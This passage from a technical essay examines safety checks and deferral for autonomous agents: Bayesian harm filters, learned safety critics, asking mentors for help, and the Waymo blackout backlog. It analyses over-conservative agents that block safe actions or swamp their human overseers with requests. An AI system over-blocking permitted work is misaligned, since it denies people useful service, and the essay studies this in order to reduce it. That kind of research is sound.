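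Bengio and colleagues tested the checks on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates these probabilities after every pull. It favours arms with high expected rewards but chooses partly at random.

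The machine explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a limit, set at roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. Arms with higher average rewards are therefore more likely to cause an explosion. An arm whose average equals the limit causes one on half of its pulls. To keep the risk below 10 per cent per pull, the agent needs an arm that averages at least 1.28 below the limit. An episode also ends after 25 pulls or if the check rejects every arm.

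The experiment compared four checks over 10,000 episodes at each of several thresholds:

| Check | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm, which a real check could not know | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over the posterior | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true probability |
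| Worst model above the cutoff, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejected almost every arm |
| Worst model above the cutoff, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower as explosions cut episodes short |
| Largest product of posterior and harm | Few, as with α near 0 | Low |

At intermediate values of α, the cutoff check performed much like the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the check to averaging on this task. A guarantee at 95 per cent confidence would need α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the range where the check is least useful.

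In a separate test, the cutoff check overestimated harm more often than the theory requires, even at large α. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the check usually underestimated harm when α was large. The good overall result came from less dangerous arms, so a designer should measure errors separately for dangerous actions.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Later work by the same group develops the check as part of a system called Scientist AI, which predicts events without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using such a predictor to reject another AI's actions when the probability of harm crosses a threshold. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define a version for releasing predictions that compares the risk of releasing one with the risk of withholding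 it:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}$$

Each p is a probability of harm averaged over the posterior, so the designer allows for errors in the estimates by setting a conservative threshold rather than by searching for a cautious model.

The comparison can change the decision about the valve. Suppose the threshold is 0.69, which blocks any action that at least doubles the odds of harm. If leaving the valve shut carries a leak risk of 0.001, opening it raises the log-odds by 3.1 and the check blocks it. If pressure builds up behind the shut valve and makes that risk 0.02, opening it raises the log-odds by only 0.12 and the check allows it.

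Log-odds can also mislead. An action that raises the risk of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent increases the log-odds by 2.3, while one that raises it from 40 to 49 per cent increases them by 0.37. The threshold of 0.69 therefore blocks the first action, which adds 0.9 percentage points of risk, and allows the second, which adds 9. A designer should limit the absolute increase as well.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole deployment, because many small increases can add up. Their theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that exceeds this limit even with the check in place. It assumes that such predictors are rare at every level of training error and that training does not favour them. It also assumes that withholding is the conservative option, which is not always true, as in the dying lake example.

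### Learned safety critics

Robots usually can't compute a posterior over complete models. Many instead use a safety critic, a neural network that learns to predict future harm from an action. A common version satisfies

$$R(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',a')]$$

where c is 1 if a violation occurs now and 0 otherwise. The critic therefore assigns risk to actions that lead towards a violation later, with less weight on more distant ones.

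Over-blocking appeared early in this research. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) reports that a critic at the start of training predicted that most actions would fail and rejected most of the safe ones. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate danger by reversing the correction in conservative Q-learning, which raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy favours.

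Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that such pessimism can make everything look dangerous, which leaves the agent with little information about which direction is safer. Their critic multiplies the conservative correction by log(1 + u), where u measures the critic's uncertainty about an action, so the correction almost disappears when u is small. The critic doubles the correction if the predicted cost is above average. The method also moves the most uncertain estimates towards those of similar, better-known cases. The agent uses the critic to limit expected cost while learning, not to block individual actions.

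The table gives average reward and, after the slash, average safety cost per episode on six simulated tasks.

| Task | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaching a goal, easier | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| Car reaching a goal, harder | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
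| Car pressing buttons, easier | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Car pressing buttons, harder | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Robot arm | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| Running robot | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues report about 40 per cent fewer safety violations. On the easier button task, that reduction is relative to an agent with no safety critic. Their critic earned more reward and incurred less cost than the conservative critic on three of the six tasks. On the harder button task, it earned three times the reward of the ordinary critic but incurred 56 per cent more cost. The results support a better trade-off between reward and cost on several tasks, but not a safety gain on every task.

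Reducing caution where a critic is confident is dangerous if the confidence is misplaced. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that learned filters can confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses this by giving uncertainty its own threshold. It replaces an action with a trained recovery movement if either the predicted risk or the uncertainty is too high. Shithil and Liu tested it on a real robot arm learning to insert a USB plug, with three three-hour sessions for each method.

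| Check during learning | Unsafe events per session | Success rate after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 71% |
| Ordinary critic | 35 | 68% |
| New critic, risk threshold only | 32 | 66% |
| New critic, risk and uncertainty thresholds | 15 | 83% |

The robot learned slightly less well with only a risk threshold than with no check. Adding the uncertainty threshold halved the unsafe events and raised the success rate, so the stricter rule made this robot more useful. Having a good recovery movement probably mattered, because a robot that merely stopped would have lost more time.

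### Choosing the threshold and the cutoff

The threshold should reflect the cost of harm compared with that of a needless block. If harm costs L times as much, blocking is better on average once the probability of harm exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+L}$$

A threshold of 0.05 implies that harm is 19 times as bad as blocking a safe action (L = 19). For the valve, whose average leak probability is 0.022, blocking is better once L exceeds about 44. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same reasoning to decide whether to release an AI model. The formula applies to the average probability. Designers who compare the threshold with the worst plausible probability instead should know that they are adding a second layer of caution.

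Risk also accumulates over a run. Bengio and colleagues point out that a harm probability of 0.1 at each of 25 steps gives a 93 per cent chance of harm overall. This explains why even the check that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at that threshold. To keep the total below 5 per cent, the limit per step would have to be about 0.002.

With enough test data, the designer can measure harm directly. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores each action of a software agent by its probability of failure times the severity of the consequences. It sets the blocking threshold as high as possible while keeping the average loss among allowed actions, plus a statistical margin, within a limit. It uses only one action from each run so that the records are independent.

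In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 40,000 records gave a margin of about 0.010 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. A policy that ran 69 per cent of actions directly had a true average loss of 0.0048, but the method could approve it only if the limit was at least 0.015. Four times as many records would halve the margin. They also tried a risk budget for each run, which raised the share of runs with serious harm from 7.0 to 11.8 per cent with the same amount of computing. Once a run had used up its budget, computing went to checking low-risk actions. These figures depend on assumed success rates for the agent's safeguards.

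The cutoff α follows from the required confidence and the prior of the least probable model the designer wants to cover. If the resulting α blocks nearly everything, the designer can choose a larger one by testing, but then loses the guarantee. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a method that instead adjusts the switching rule as prediction errors appear. In simulation, this method had fewer violations than a fixed threshold. It limits the long-run error rate, so it cannot rule out an early disaster.

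### How over-blocking shows

The most direct sign of over-conservatism is the share of safe actions that the check blocks, which the designer should report together with the share of dangerous actions it misses. In familiar conditions, Shithil and Liu's critic flagged 14 per cent of safe USB runs and missed 18 per cent of unsafe ones. With unfamiliar objects and cable layouts, false alarms fell to 9 per cent, which alone would have looked like an improvement, but misses rose to 43 per cent.

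In a simulator, the designer can also compare the agent's check with one that uses the true probability of harm at the same threshold. If the agent's check blocks many actions that the other allows, it is too uncertain or too pessimistic. If both block nearly everything, the threshold is too low for the task. Another sign of over-conservatism is that lowering the threshold over some range reduces reward but not harm.

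The designer should find out which model is causing the blocks, as with the jumps in a sweep over set sizes. If most blocks come from one improbable model, a safe test of that model may help more than a looser threshold. For example, a pressure test might pass every sound or worn valve but only one cracked valve in ten. A pass would then cut the cracked-valve model's posterior from 0.02 to about 0.002. With α at 0.01, the check would drop that model and allow the action, and with equal priors the guarantee would still hold at 95 per cent confidence.

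## Deciding when to defer and what to do while no answer comes

When a check blocks an action and no safe test can settle the doubt, the agent can still defer to a mentor who knows more. This lets a cautious agent keep working where it would otherwise refuse. But each question takes some of the mentor's time, and the agent has to do something until the answer arrives.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward at every later step and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which.

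No learning method can solve this alone. Imagine two worlds that differ only in which of two actions leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. The agent can't observe any difference between the worlds until after it chooses, so it picks the first action with the same probability p in both. It therefore ends up in Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, so in at least one of them the probability is one half or more.

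Suppose the agent can also stay where it is for a reward of 0.1 per step, while Heaven gives 1 per step and Hell gives 0. The max-min objective then selects staying forever. No other policy has a better worst case, so the agent isn't over-conservative given what it knows, even though it may be giving up nine tenths of the possible reward. The agent can solve this problem by asking a single question of a mentor who knows the way.

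Most learning theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone occasionally resets it. In other results, such as the regret theorem for the Golden Handcuffs agent, regret is measured only from the state the agent has reached, so an agent that goes straight to Hell incurs none. Plaut and colleagues use a stricter measure. They compare the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start in the same state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1.

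### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The agent that Plaut and colleagues designed asks when its situation is unlike those in which it has already had help. At each step it does the following:

1. A learner trained on the mentor's earlier answers proposes an action.
2. Among the stored states in which the mentor took that same action, the agent finds the one nearest to its present state.
3. If even that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks, does what the mentor would do, and stores the state with the answer.
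4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. On a small random share of steps it asks anyway, to keep training the learner.

The words "that same action" in step 2 matter because seeing the mentor brake once in a nearly identical situation is no reason to think accelerating is safe there.

The method relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Let μ(s,a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and let π^m be the mentor's policy. For any two states s and s′,

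$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right| \;\le\; L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Using the mentor's action from a similar state therefore causes little loss, and L limits how quickly the loss can grow with the distance between the states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the designer would need to describe states in a way that places the two spots far apart.

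The safety argument multiplies two quantities. When the agent acts without asking and gets it wrong, the mentor has taken the same action within a distance ε, so the mistake costs at most Lε. And the learner makes a limited number of mistakes, because each random check that catches one improves it. With k random checks in T steps, the number of mistakes is at most of the order of

$$\frac{T}{k}\left(d\ln k + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

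Here d is the VC dimension of the class of policies the mentor might have, the largest number of states on which those policies can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. The number σ, at most 1, describes how evenly the environment spreads the states it presents. A lower σ allows the environment to concentrate on difficult states.

For an n-dimensional state and T steps, the theorem sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With two dimensions and a million steps, ε is 0.01 and k is 100,000. If d and σ are both 1 and we ignore constant factors, the learner makes about 125 mistakes, each adding at most 0.01L to the summed probability of catastrophe, for a total of at most about 1.25L. That total is 0.125 when L is 0.1, but when L is 1 it exceeds 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

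The final theorem covers ordinary rewards in environments with irreversible steps. Under it, the agent's regret and its number of questions each grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), times factors that depend on the problem. Both are therefore sublinear and tend to 0 as a share of T. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, and the agent never needs to observe a reward.

The agent needs to know which policies the mentor might be following, and this class must be simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that without such a condition, any agent that asks a sublinear number of questions can do arbitrarily badly. Even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the agent must keep asking or it will almost certainly cause one.

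A practical weakness of the theorem is its assumption that the agent computes distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still a major open problem. Distance is hard to measure because two photographs of a bus may differ only in whether a small sign is folded out, and that small difference may determine whether driving past is safe.

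### Asking when models of the mentor disagree

An agent can also decide when to ask without measuring distance. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an agent that keeps a list of models of its mentor and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It sets aside the improbable models with the same kind of cutoff α that Bengio and colleagues use to check actions for harm. The agent then assigns each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the mentor with the probability left over.

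For example, suppose two models remain for a car near a junction:

| | Brake | Slow down | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the mentor | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second model of the mentor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| What the agent does itself | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.8, so the agent asks 20 per cent of the time. If a third model that gave braking a probability of 1 also passed the cutoff, the minimums for the other two actions would fall to 0 and the agent would ask half the time.

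As long as the true model is among those kept, the agent never chooses an action by itself more often than the mentor would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to bound the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the mentor in control. The agent can also imitate a mentor who acts at random. If under every kept model the mentor chooses between two actions with equal probability, the agent does the same without asking. The distance rule, by contrast, assumes a mentor who always does the same thing in the same state.

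Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) also uses Bayesian inference, but it is designed to outperform the mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, the mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then approach the best possible reward, whereas the distance rule guarantees only a result close to the mentor's. To get this stronger guarantee, Kosoy assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. The two pessimistic Bayesian agents described earlier defer based on estimated values.

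### Asking when several actions remain possible

Robots that plan with a language model often use conformal prediction, the calibration method that can also set the radius of an uncertainty set. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced the best-known version, KnowNo. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which one they mean. The language model lists candidate actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps those above a threshold, acts if only one is left, and asks if there are more.

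The designer finds the threshold in the same way as the radius, here from 199 situations in which the right action is known. The error in each is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that action. For a target of 85 per cent, the designer uses the 170th smallest error. If that is 0.75, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then leave two actions, so the robot asks, while 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 leave only one, so it acts. For a target of 99 per cent, the designer uses the 198th smallest error. If that is 0.97, the threshold drops to 0.03 and the robot asks in both cases.

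The method guarantees that the kept actions include the right one at the target rate, provided new situations are exchangeable with the calibration ones. It doesn't limit the number of questions. If the language model's probabilities are poorly informed, the threshold will be low and the agent will ask constantly, so the rate of asking is a useful measure of how informative those probabilities are. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so the errors may all fall in the dangerous ones. Very high targets need a lot of data. With 199 calibration situations the designer can guarantee at most 99.5 per cent, and guaranteeing 99.9 per cent requires at least 999.

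| Rule | The agent asks when | Main requirement | Questions in T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | The mentor has not taken the proposed action in any nearby state | A reliable measure of distance and a learnable mentor | Order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Disagreement | Plausible models of the mentor differ | A list that contains the true model of the mentor | Order of T^(2/3) |
| Calibrated set | More than one action passes the threshold | New situations that resemble the calibration data | No limit |

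The figure for the disagreement rule follows from a theorem of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. If we cube the agent's probability of asking at each step and add up the results over its whole lifetime, the total has a finite expected value.

### What a sublinear number of questions means in practice

The exponents suggest that an agent can still need considerable help after a while, even if the number of questions it asks grows sublinearly. The table below applies the distance rule's exponent and omits all constant factors.

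| Dimensions of the state | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps | Steps until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten dimensions, the agent still asks at every other step after a million steps, and ten numbers is very few to describe a street or a patient. The constants can loosen the bound further, because one of them is the width of the region the agent visits raised to the power n, the number of dimensions. If that region is 2 units wide, the factor is 1,024 in ten dimensions, and the bound allows a question at every step.

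Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. This is because the agent starts with no knowledge and must ask questions across the whole space. They expect an initial dataset could improve the bounds significantly, and most real projects have one.

For the disagreement rule, T^(2/3) gives 10,000 questions in a million steps, regardless of how many dimensions the state has. But this figure also leaves out a constant, which is larger when the cutoff α is smaller and when the true model of the mentor has a lower prior probability.

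None of these bounds covers when the agent asks its questions. An agent that asks 10,000 times in a million steps might ask once every hundred steps, which one person could handle, or 10,000 times in a row after something in its surroundings changes. The theorems don't distinguish these cases because they assume the mentor answers at once. They also cover only one agent, whereas a company that runs a thousand copies of the same agent in the same city should expect them all to become uncertain at the same moment.

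### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had 829 driverless taxis in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and can usually cross by themselves, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it may proceed and waits for the reply.

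Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began to fail at about noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and tried to park the cars or bring them back.

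The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to move the rest. Waymo pointed out that the total includes ordinary traffic delays, so not all the stops happened at dark signals. A San Francisco County Transportation Authority summary of a later city hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars.

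*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

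The city's records need careful reading because staff kept them to run emergency services, not to assess driverless cars, and could not always separate the cars' effect from the blackout's. A Waymo also blocked firefighters at the substation, but slow confirmations don't explain this, because it happened at 2:20 pm, well before the backlog. But the city believes that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, so stopping new trips did not clear the streets.

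Waymo said in its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller and was now adjusting them to its current scale. This suggests that the deferral rule was reasonable for a few cars but became over-conservative for hundreds. The high share of cars that eventually drove on also suggests the rule was over-conservative, but less strongly than it seems to, because a car that proceeds after getting confirmation may have needed it. Waymo noted that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the help had been necessary.

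Outside experts put more of the blame on the organisation. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that he saw a failure of operational management rather than a fault in the cars' software. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators need rules for how companies use remote help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive during the blackout to get the cars off the road, and later said the company should be more proactive.

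In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that a car has not reached a safe state if its fallback is to pause in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Smith also suspected that companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle. Some of the stranded cars were blocking one another, so helpers may have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

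Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces questions. According to SFCTA, Waymo apologised at the hearing in March 2026 and described more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency. Waymo declined to say how many remote workers it has per car.

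California's new rules for autonomous vehicles require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials order cars out of an area electronically (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The 30-second limit does not apply to questions from the cars. After a separate event on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars were involved in gridlock, Lurie asked for statewide standards for emergencies and large gatherings (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Proposed federal standards would keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

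### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published its request rates for that evening, so I illustrate how such a backlog develops with invented numbers. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars sends 2,000 requests an hour to ten operators, who can each answer 60 an hour. Together they answer 600, so the backlog grows by 1,400 an hour. A car that sends a request after half an hour joins a queue of 700 and would wait about 70 minutes, even though an operator needs only one minute to answer each request.

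The queue cannot grow at that rate for long, because waiting cars send no new requests. When all 800 cars are moving, they send 2,000 requests an hour, or 2.5 each. Once 560 are waiting, the other 240 send 600 an hour, the most the operators can handle. The system settles there, with 70 per cent of the fleet stopped and an average wait of 56 minutes. This might look stable on a dashboard, because the operators eventually answer every request.

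Hiring enough operators to keep up with 2,000 requests an hour would be expensive, since it would take 34 and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of questions works better. If the requests concern only 100 junctions, operators could answer once for each junction and check it again every 12 minutes. Ten operators can manage the resulting 500 answers an hour. Waymo's new option of marking a blacked-out region applies the same idea on a larger scale.

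### A budget for questions

The designer should base the budget for questions on how many the mentors can answer in the worst hour, not on an average day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty in normal traffic. Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that answers take seconds on average and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. But these figures describe ordinary conditions, in which cars mostly need help for unrelated reasons. Outsiders also have little way to check them. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars request help.

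To test the budget, the designer can consider events that would make many agents uncertain at once, such as a blackout, a flood or a faulty software update, and count the requests that would arrive if every agent in the area asked. If the total is more than the mentors can handle, some requests must be cut, and it is better to decide in advance which ones. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will put fewer cars on the road if necessary. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began.

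The value of asking also depends on how long the answer takes. Suppose a car has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong if it proceeds, a mistake carries a loss of 100, and each minute spent waiting in a traffic lane carries a loss of 1. Proceeding has an expected loss of 2. If the mentor always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile only when the expected wait is under two minutes. A fixed rule such as "ask whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds 1 per cent" doesn't account for the wait, so the car keeps adding questions to the queue even when the mentor can't answer them in time.

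An agent shouldn't become bolder just because its mentors are busy. Mentors tend to be busiest when conditions are abnormal, which is also when the agent's own estimates are least reliable. If a mistake carries a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, the expected loss from proceeding is 200, and even a 56-minute wait carries a smaller loss. Waymo's change is easier to defend because it gives the cars new information. With data about the blackout, a car can attribute a dark signal to the outage and be less uncertain about what to do.

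### A fallback that is itself safe

In the example where a mistake carries a loss of 10,000, the car may also be able to pull over and park, for a loss of 10 in all. If so, it should do that rather than proceed or wait in the lane, unless an answer will come within ten minutes. Engineers call such a state a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one, so that stopping in a live lane would not qualify.

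As with waiting in the three-model example, a designer shouldn't assume that stopping is harmless. The harm also depends on how many others stop. One car stopped at a junction is a nuisance, but thirty can block ambulances and the crews sent to move the cars. A fallback that is safe for a single agent may therefore be unsafe for a fleet, so the designer should test it with many agents using it at once.

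The fallback should also work without help. Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars can keep driving and find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the remote staff. During the blackout, the cars could still reach the staff, but answers came slowly, and some cars waited where they were. A designer should treat a late answer like a lost connection. The car should also ask for help while it can still reach the kerb, because once it has stopped at the front of a queue it may have nowhere to go.

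If no answer comes within a time limit, the agent withdraws its request and moves to the safe state. Withdrawing the request keeps operators from spending time on cars that no longer need them. The limit should be shorter where waiting does more harm, perhaps a few seconds on a level crossing and several minutes in a car park. In the example with 800 cars, a two-minute limit would clear the lanes for other people but leave much of the fleet parked and out of service.

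The SFMTA asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, consult local agencies on those plans, and test them in joint exercises. Waymo had argued in its January filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the proceeding needed to address. The SFMTA's case is stronger on this point, because the delayed ambulance was a safety problem even though no car drove dangerously.

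### A mentor who may be wrong

An agent that defers may get a prompt answer that is wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

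The car had been right to stop and was the first vehicle to do so. The companies told Markey that their cars can reject unsafe advice, but Markey's report cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. A car can fairly easily reject a path that would hit a cyclist, because it can see the cyclist, but it has more difficulty rejecting an answer about something it was unsure of.

An agent can handle this by treating the answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure that the bus's signals are active, and remote workers give the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time. A "No" multiplies the 9 to 1 odds that the signals are active by 0.02/0.98, which leaves a probability of about 16 per cent. That is far too high for driving past children, so the car should stay where it is and ask someone else. A second "No" would reduce the probability to about 0.4 per cent if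 the two workers' errors were independent, but they may not be, since both would be looking at the same camera images.

The theorems on deferral don't cover this kind of error. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who is not optimal, but then guarantee only that their agent does nearly as well as that mentor. An agent that asks in every unfamiliar situation will copy the mentor's mistakes there. The designer should therefore measure how often mentors are wrong on the questions the agent actually asks, at both busy and quiet times, because people with a long queue may answer too quickly.

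## Letting caution shrink as the agent learns

A mentor can't answer every question, so a cautious agent also has to learn from its own actions. But when pessimism makes the agent avoid an action, it collects no data on that action, so its uncertainty about it never falls and the agent keeps avoiding it.

### How pessimism confirms itself

Suppose a known action gives a reward of 0.5 per step and an untried one gives an unknown average reward between 0.2 and 0.9. A max-min agent compares 0.5 with the worst case, 0.2, and takes the known action. Because it never tries the other action, the range is still 0.2 to 0.9 after a thousand steps, and the agent keeps making the same choice. The slot-machine agent kept to its familiar arm for all 100 pulls for the same reason.

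Planning ahead doesn't make a max-min agent explore. Suppose a policy tries the new action 50 times and then keeps whichever action yields more. Over 1,000 steps, the known action yields 500. If the new action yields 0.2 per step, the trials lose 50 × 0.3 = 15 and the policy earns 485. If it yields 0.9, the policy earns 900, a gain of 400. The max-min agent still chooses a certain 500 over a worst case of 485. If these were the only two cases, an agent that maximised the average would run the trials whenever the good case had a probability above 15/415, or about 3.6 per cent.

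This changes little when rewards are random. If each step gives a reward of either 0 or 1, the agent may wrongly keep an action that averages 0.45, but the two actions are so similar that the mistake loses little reward. The expected loss is at most 15 if the agent switches only when more than 25 of the 50 trials give a reward of 1.

*Selfconfirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2014) describes the same trap in a game. A player can take a sure payment slightly above 1 or guess whether an opponent will choose heads or tails. A right guess pays 2 and a wrong one pays 1 in the low-stakes version, while in the high-stakes version they pay 4 and 0. If opponents choose heads half the time, guessing averages 1.5 in the low-stakes version and 2 in the high-stakes version. But a max-min player who takes the sure payment never sees an opponent choose,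 so it cannot rule out that every guess would be wrong, and it takes the sure payment forever. A player with a milder dislike of uncertainty may settle on the low-stakes version, because it has learned the odds there. The trap depends on the player making a definite guess, since guessing by coin toss would secure an average of 2 in the high-stakes version whatever the opponents did.

The players in that model don't experiment on purpose. In *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) studied a decision-maker who does, and found that aversion to uncertainty still tends to discourage experiments and makes the decision-maker more likely to get stuck with an inferior choice.

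### The hot stove effect

Even a learner without any pessimism tends to undervalue options it has stopped trying. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. A learner that repeats whatever went well soon discovers when it has overrated an option, but it stops trying options it has underrated and so never corrects those estimates. Denrell and March showed that this biases learners against risky and new options in particular.

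A learner can come to underestimate an option just by sampling it less after poor early results. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which payoffs vary around a true mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Ten new payoffs dilute an early average of +1 to an expected 2/12, while one new payoff dilutes an early average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. The final average across all learners is −0.141, and about 59 per cent of them finish with an average below zero. Bayesian learners' estimates are right on average, but Denrell proved that most of them are also too low if payoffs and prior are normal.

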